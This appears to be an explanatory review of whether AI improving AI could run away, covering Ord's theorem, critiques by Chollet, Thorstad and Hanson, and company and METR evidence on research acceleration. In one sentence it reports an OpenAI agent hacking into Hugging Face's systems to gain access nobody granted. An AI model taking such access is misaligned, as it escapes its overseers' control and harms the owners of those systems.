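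Ever-shorter turns add up to a finite time only if they shrink fast enough. Turns of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to two years. But the total for turns of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on grows without limit, even though these turns also become arbitrarily short.

Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of all the turns add up to a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. If turns shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, even when each turn brings a far larger gain than the one before. A singularity is still possible with shrinking gains if the turns shorten fast enough.

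In the usual continuous models, faster-than-exponential growth nearly always ends in a singularity, but in models that proceed in discrete steps, it usually does not.

### Solomonoff's four years, with and without a floor

Solomonoff's 1985 account of the runaway gives a simple example. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and AI then takes over the research that keeps it doubling. Faster computers make the AI researchers faster too, so each doubling takes half as long as the last:

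2 years + 1 year + 6 months + 3 months + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into those four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double with each generation of machines. Infinitely many generations would still fit into a finite time if the tenth were 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, but not if they were only 10 and 100 times as fast.

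Ord notes several practical obstacles to this, such as the time factories need to switch to a new kind of chip. Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than three months.

| Years since the start | Speed without feedback, doubling every two years | Speed with feedback and no floor | Speed with feedback and a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 4 times | 4 times |
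| 3.5 | 3.4 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 3.7 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 4 times | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | 5.7 times | – | 512 times |
| 6 | 8 times | – | 8,192 times |

The floor prevents the singularity. Once the floor takes effect, speed doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year. Four doublings used to take eight years, so each year still brings eight years' worth of progress at the old pace. The two versions with feedback are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so measurements of computing speed during that time could not distinguish them.

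### Training runs and ways around them

Training runs are probably the most important limit on the speed of AI research. They can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues warn that this could hold back progress even if each generation improves on the last by a growing amount.

In their worked example, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. If each turn of the loop took three months and brought only one doubling, progress would never be more than one and a half times as fast as at the start. For progress to become ten times as fast, with a doubling about every two weeks, each new model would have to use software about 100 times as good as the last one's.

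Such large steps between models may not be possible. Ord warns that if they happened, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive.

Companies may not need a full training run for every improvement, since they can repeat post-training on the same model or give it better tools. More efficient training would also help. If training became twice as efficient, a company could produce the same model in six weeks instead of three months, or train a better model in the same three months, but it could not get the full benefit of both.

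Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An agent can redesign the program around it within seconds, but it is unlikely to keep improving forever this way with the same underlying model. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI could shorten many of these loops considerably, but Ord thinks each probably has a minimum length.

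Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an intelligence explosion, and that it is unclear how far workarounds can go. A company that has to train a new model from scratch for every important advance would need at least months for each one, while a company that can keep improving an existing model might need as little as days.

### How many researchers can work at once

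Dividing research among millions of AI researchers won't necessarily make it faster. The growth model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this assumption implausible.

Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at the same time. Trammell calls anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research and recombine the results "parallelization technology". Progress then depends on either the amount of research labour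 or the ability to use it all at once, whichever is scarcer.

If full automation makes labour grow rapidly, there are three possibilities:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows. The ordinary growth model then still applies.
- It improves more slowly than labour grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
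- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In the worked example, where r is 1.39, progress would slow down if each doubling of software quality raised the number of researchers who could usefully work at once by less than about 65%. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to show that an explosion would follow.

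Trammell sees two reasons why AI research cannot be split up without limit. First, some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not make any single one finish sooner. Second, a million researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their findings together.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over from people. For now, the copies' similarity is also a weakness because they tend to share the same biases. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may later be able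 to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that routine work such as tuning and scaling experiments can run in parallel, but that new insights come one after another, so extra copies of an AI do not help produce them. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could still have a year's worth of insights in less than four days, which would look fast to people, though it would seem slow to the AI.

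Running more copies of an AI researcher probably helps at least a little, because different researchers can follow different hunches and a useful result from one can save the others time. In an Anthropic experiment, agents that shared their findings made much more progress on an AI safety problem than two human researchers had. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the experiment did not test how the result depended on the number of agents.

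Trammell suggests a way to measure how fast parallelization technology improves. Researchers could give larger and larger teams of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work, then see whether better coordination tools raise it. Until someone runs this test, the rate of improvement is almost entirely unknown.

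### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord's theorem allows a singularity only if the generation time can shrink to zero, so a minimum generation time would rule one out. Training runs, experiments and the speed of hardware all make such a minimum very likely.

Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's success rate on a certain kind of task reaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. METR's time horizon is a similar measure, and could in theory become infinite for a system that still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

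Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, human research drives steady exponential growth. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off when improvements run out.

None of this makes the pace safe. Even without a singularity or continued acceleration, a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade's worth of advances every year. Forethought's conclusion that the first fully automated AI researchers could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months is therefore compatible with Ord's theorem, if the slow steps allow enough turns in that time or the turns bring large enough gains.

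The theorem makes rising growth rates harder to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would never become infinite. Measurements over a limited period cannot show how long such a rise will last. Ord suggests that governments might also require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the first stage of training and for reinforcement learning.

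## Arguments that intelligence does not grow this way

Most people who doubt that the feedback loop would run away still accept the idea that AI systems grow more intelligent by working on AI. Other critics reject that idea, arguing that intelligence is not a quantity inside a machine that the machine can keep raising, or that raising it would change much less than Good supposed.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes how fast the models improve from how fast that improvement changes the economy and society, two questions that people often confuse. A correct argument about one may have no bearing on the other. For example, an AI company could lose control of its systems before most other companies had decided whether to buy them.

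### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that the two began on a blog in late 2008 and continued in person in 2011. They used "foom" to mean a sudden takeoff by a single AI.

The economist Robin Hanson argued from the history of innovation that most progress comes from very many small improvements, which different people find in different places and then sell or copy. A steel company with a better furnace still buys its coal, machines and software from others, who are improving too. To get ahead of the rest of the world, one AI project would have to improve itself faster than the whole economy improves everything the project could otherwise buy.

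Hanson expected people to learn how to run human brains as software, which would make workers cheap to copy and quickly transform the economy. But he disagreed that one system would leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's fullest answer is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report included in the book. It examines how much more able a mind becomes when it uses its ability to improve itself, and takes some of its evidence from human evolution. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a larger one only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky explains that he inferred from this growth that additional brain brought increasing returns over that period, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving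 as well. Chimpanzees had no way to get these gains by trading for them or copying them.

The evolution of the human brain is indirect evidence about self-improving AI, because natural selection enlarged human brains and they did not redesign themselves. Language and larger groups may also explain why a bigger brain became worth having, in which case much of the gain belonged to communities rather than individuals.

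Later evidence gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. No company is far ahead of its rivals in 2026, and much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data and many modest changes, as Hanson would expect. In Yudkowsky's favour, a handful of general models now do work that would once have needed thousands of separate programs. He has written that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than even he had argued to Hanson.

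Hanson's argument is about who gains power from AI research. If it is right, a takeover by one project is less likely, but research as a whole could still speed up, because ten companies that shared every advance could all accelerate together. The argument is somewhat weaker if companies keep their best models for their own use, because rivals then cannot buy or copy them.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

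In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that general intelligence does not exist because every real mind is specialised. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He also suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human company never acquire language. Most of what a person can do depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, he argued, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, much as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output.

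Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past reveals nothing about the future, and people do not live in one of those. He used coin flips to show how one learner can be more general than another. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, gives the chance that the next flip will be heads after M heads and N tails:

chance of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

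After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads at about two-thirds. A program that always answers 73% is slightly better if the true chance is 73%, but far off if it is 7%, whereas the rule's estimate soon gets close in either case. A person is more general still, because they can notice that a coin is strictly alternating between heads and tails, which the rule cannot detect. The example shows that generality comes in degrees, but not how many degrees there are above the human one.

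Chollet's argument from culture is harder to answer. He argued that civilisation can build an AI more capable than a person by drawing on billions of brains, thousands of years and a vast store of books and tools, but that no individual could. He concluded that a single AI would be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet by citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed what people had learned about it. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves online, which suggests that combining human brains is not very efficient. One chess game is weak evidence, and Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, unlike most of science. Language models are better evidence, and they partly support each side. Their abilities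 come from human culture, as Chollet would expect, but that culture was available as text, which a model can absorb in a few months of training.

Chollet's other main argument is about science, which he considered perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. Better science produces better instruments and more scientists, yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Scientists also need ever longer training and cover ever narrower fields.

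Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science. He blamed its slow progress on human bureaucracy and on each new person's need to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can be copied. He also pointed to world economic output, which has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that exponential growth cannot happen in practice, but growth of a few percent a year is too slow to be an explosion.

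The growth model also predicts that output will stay steady as research effort grows if discoveries do not add more researchers, so this history alone is not enough to tell whether fully automated research would speed up.

Mathematics has sped up since Chollet wrote that it was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. Human brains were evidently a bottleneck in mathematics, at least, though Chollet had claimed they were never a significant one in designing AI. The mathematical evidence doesn't carry over fully to AI research, because AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas, whereas mathematicians can check a proof without them, and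 a computer can often do it quickly.

### How much evidence sustained growth needs

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of Good's argument in 2010. It depends on the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the original and the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as capable.

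Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

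Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better at design, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this samples a single moment, the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

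Bostrom's version has an equation:

rate of intelligence growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, I, while recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I². With Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

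The claim that recalcitrance falls is doubtful. Bostrom based it on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and assumed that roughly constant effort had achieved this. Thorstad cites economists who found that the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Effort was therefore not constant, and recalcitrance was rising.

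However, this does not rule out an explosion. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over that period, at one doubling every two years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold, although the effort figure includes spending on equipment as well as people. Good ideas became harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop in which better chips supplied the extra research effort.

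Thorstad also argues that better hardware does not bring proportional gains in intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether a gain counts as linear depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad invited believers in runaway growth to supply a measure of ability that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, though it measures the length of tasks and not intelligence. The software loop also does not depend entirely on gains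 in intelligence, because an efficiency gain produces more AI researchers even if none of them is cleverer.

Thorstad's case is therefore strongest against the claim that AI will become thousands of times as intelligent as humans, a quantity nobody has defined, and weaker against the claim that it will compress several years of AI research into one. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, applies the same doubts to recent data and estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects extremely rapid progress, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

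### Ability, power and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the limits set by institutions rather than laboratories. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed limits, and better models remove only some of them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because replacing it requires many organisations to act together.

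Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at a task without any authority, money or access, and people decide how much of these to give it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the system. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, skilled people with simple tools can already extract almost all the information in the available data.

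The economic record of 2026 fits this account fairly well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses had grown 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the recent range for growth, even though AI was by then solving famous problems in mathematics. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Chollet as saying that AI cannot do a single job from 2022 end to end.

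*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that history may be a poor guide here. When machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it isn't clear what work people would move to. This is a reason to doubt that AI's final effect will be normal, but not a reason to doubt that it will arrive slowly.

Slow adoption would do little to delay AI research, because a company can use its own new model immediately. The distinction between capability and power is also weaker for agents that are good at hacking, because they can gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agent did when it entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

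Narayanan has since extended the argument to research. In September 2026, when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research Claude was leading, he replied that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He pointed to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need their engineers and release software only moderately faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a similar gap. According to MIT Sloan (September 2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

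Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. He values this human bottleneck because it gives people enough points at which to oversee the process. A closed loop without people could destroy that control, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. On this point Narayanan, a leading sceptic, largely agrees with the advocates of safeguards, although they disagree about how close the danger is.

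### Societies of agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that it is a mistake to imagine superintelligence as a single mind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, not from upgrades to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped to run. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working and arguing with an even larger number of AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city.

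Some of the evidence comes from inside AI models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, often produce what reads like a debate between voices that question and correct one another. Developers had not trained them to do this. The behavior increased when training rewarded only correct answers, and experiments that deliberately encouraged it showed that it helped the models solve hard problems. This supports the view that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it does not show that the disagreement has to involve a wider society, because all the voices belong to one neural network.

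E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of human collectives, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument from Chollet. Society's experience with hydrogen bombs, he wrote, would not make a supernova safe, and a precedent for one feedback loop does not show that a far faster one is safe.

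Societies of AI agents can work very quickly. Live Science (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This supports Evans and colleagues' account of how AI makes progress, since no single agent did the work. But one company ran all of the agents on its own chips. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that it matters little whether people face a hundred agents or one, if the hundred behave as though they had a single goal. Chan and colleagues' scenario already involves a workforce of AI researchers.

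The argument therefore counts against the idea of a lone "seed" AI, but not against the possibility of fast research. It matters more for choosing safeguards. Evans and colleagues think that correcting models one at a time, as a parent corrects a child, cannot work for billions of agents. They propose institutions with defined roles, like those in a courtroom, and public AI systems that audit private ones.

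A society of agents also needs members who think differently from one another, and copies of one model may not. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports a direct test of whether agents can do AI research. The experimenters gave agents research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the research, ignoring feedback and continuing with approaches that had obviously failed.

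This is better evidence about research speed than most of the philosophical arguments, because it tests the work that the loop depends on. Salvaggio attributes the models' weaknesses to training on automatically checkable answers, which makes them better at mathematics and code without teaching them to choose a question or start again. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against ranking minds on a single scale, and a system that can settle a famous conjecture but cannot abandon a bad experiment shows why. Narayanan, whose own research found similar weaknesses, gives them little weight because companies may soon overcome them.

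### The charge of hype

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about self-improvement because it is good for business. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic published its June 2026 warning days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe Anthropic really wanted to slow down. He thought the growing share of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made a great leap.

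AI companies have a motive to promote the idea of runaway superintelligence, since investors will pay more for a company they expect to build it. But Good and Solomonoff wrote about the idea long before that motive existed, and had no financial stake in it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Some of the harshest warnings also come from outside the industry. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

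The companies also seem to believe what they say. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes a report that OpenAI prioritizes building AI that can do AI research over making models that sell. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to put its products second, though the companies' belief in the plan is not evidence that it will work.

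The suspicion is more reasonable when outsiders cannot check the figures behind a claim. Anthropic commissioned METR to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's progress. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic then cut from the published report the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

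## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures on how much AI helps with their research. The easiest to collect, such as the share of code that AI writes, are the least useful for judging whether AI progress is accelerating. Tests on set tasks are more useful, and the best evidence comes from comparing how fast one company's models improve now with how fast they improved before.

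### What the companies count

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote only a few percent of the company's code. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%. By September it was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). The typical engineer also added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and according to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

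If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Estimates of Anthropic's overall research progress don't show a jump anywhere near that large. Code output measures only quantity, and agents can write a lot of code that adds little. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

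Even so, that much extra code probably reflects some real speedup in research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, provided that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The speedup is well below eightfold because research also includes work other than coding. For example, if coding and all other work count equally, and each can partly replace the other (a σ of 1), then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. It is also uncertain whether the code is as good as before. Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but they did not all agree.

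Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026, the company estimated the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. This is a more direct measure of AI's effect on research speed than a count of code, but the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and projects led by Claude do not necessarily finish sooner.

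OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It rises if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, even when the agents have not improved, and it can fall while the agents get better if researchers give them more ambitious tasks.

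Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking, without getting tired. The author considers this very unlikely. An employee who writes a program in a quarter of the time may sincerely report a fourfold gain even though the rest of their work is no faster.

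### How people misjudge their own speed

A trial by METR shows that such impressions can be wrong. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, yet the developers thought AI had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

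That result is now out of date, because the tools have improved a lot since early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in an estimated 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates include no effect.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider even these estimates unreliable, for three main reasons:

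- Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any tasks without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the likeliest to refuse, so the trial would understate the speedup.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join.
- Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

So in 2026 nobody has a good controlled measurement of how much AI speeds up skilled programmers. One may be difficult to get, because a trial needs people willing to work without AI. The speedup is probably well above what the second trial found, but the first trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing.

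### Tests on set tasks

Tests avoid this difficulty because a program can score the result. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

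This test is a small version of the research loop. The 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast, because specialists have probably already removed most of the waste from the code for those models. The test also sets the goal and the measure of success, and choosing these is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgment. The company reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed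 the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, suggested something better than the researcher's decision 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures do not show that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments at which a person had made a poor decision. The rise is more meaningful, since all the models faced the same moments, though it also depends on Claude judging its own suggestions fairly.

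METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. This measure covers a wider range of work and comes from outside the AI companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months.

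METR's update also includes tasks without a simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff, who design such evaluations for a living, did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

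A long time horizon therefore shows that a model can carry out a substantial, well-defined project, such as making a piece of software faster, but not that it could have chosen the project. A steady doubling also doesn't show that progress is accelerating. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months both this year and next, its growth rate is high but constant.

There is some public evidence that the rate itself has risen. Anthropic notes that the doubling time fell from seven months to about four. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in several measures of ability and found that three had accelerated. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. Abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

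### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public tests can show that models are improving faster, but finding out whether AI is the reason requires evidence from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study of this kind so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method in detail. From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

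According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team worked from records and interviews and did not try out unreleased models itself. It did see those models' scores, and for a model that Anthropic never released, it could use the date when most employees gained access.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark results into one score, so researchers can compare models from different years even after the older tests become too easy. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The table shows METR's estimates and how many months Anthropic would have needed at its old pace to make a year's progress at the new one.

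| Analysis | Pace compared with before | One year's progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times | 23 |
| Main analysis, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 24 |

The 95% interval, whose lower end is still a large acceleration, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate changes much more if METR makes a different assumption about how task difficulty varies, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 times would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up at all. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish, and METR said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.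 Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this judgment.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so part of the acceleration could be a return to normal.

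Anthropic's progress may have become permanently faster, or it may have jumped once with Mythos Preview, which scored far above earlier models. A single jump would not compound. The unreleased models that came after Mythos make a lasting change more plausible. dprkay's Shortform (2026), posted on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If so, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain, though progress since then would still be faster than before.

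METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and other causes about 0.2. Those causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli could still be right that AI explains less than half of the acceleration once extra compute for experiments is counted. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the published report.

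The redactions cover key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

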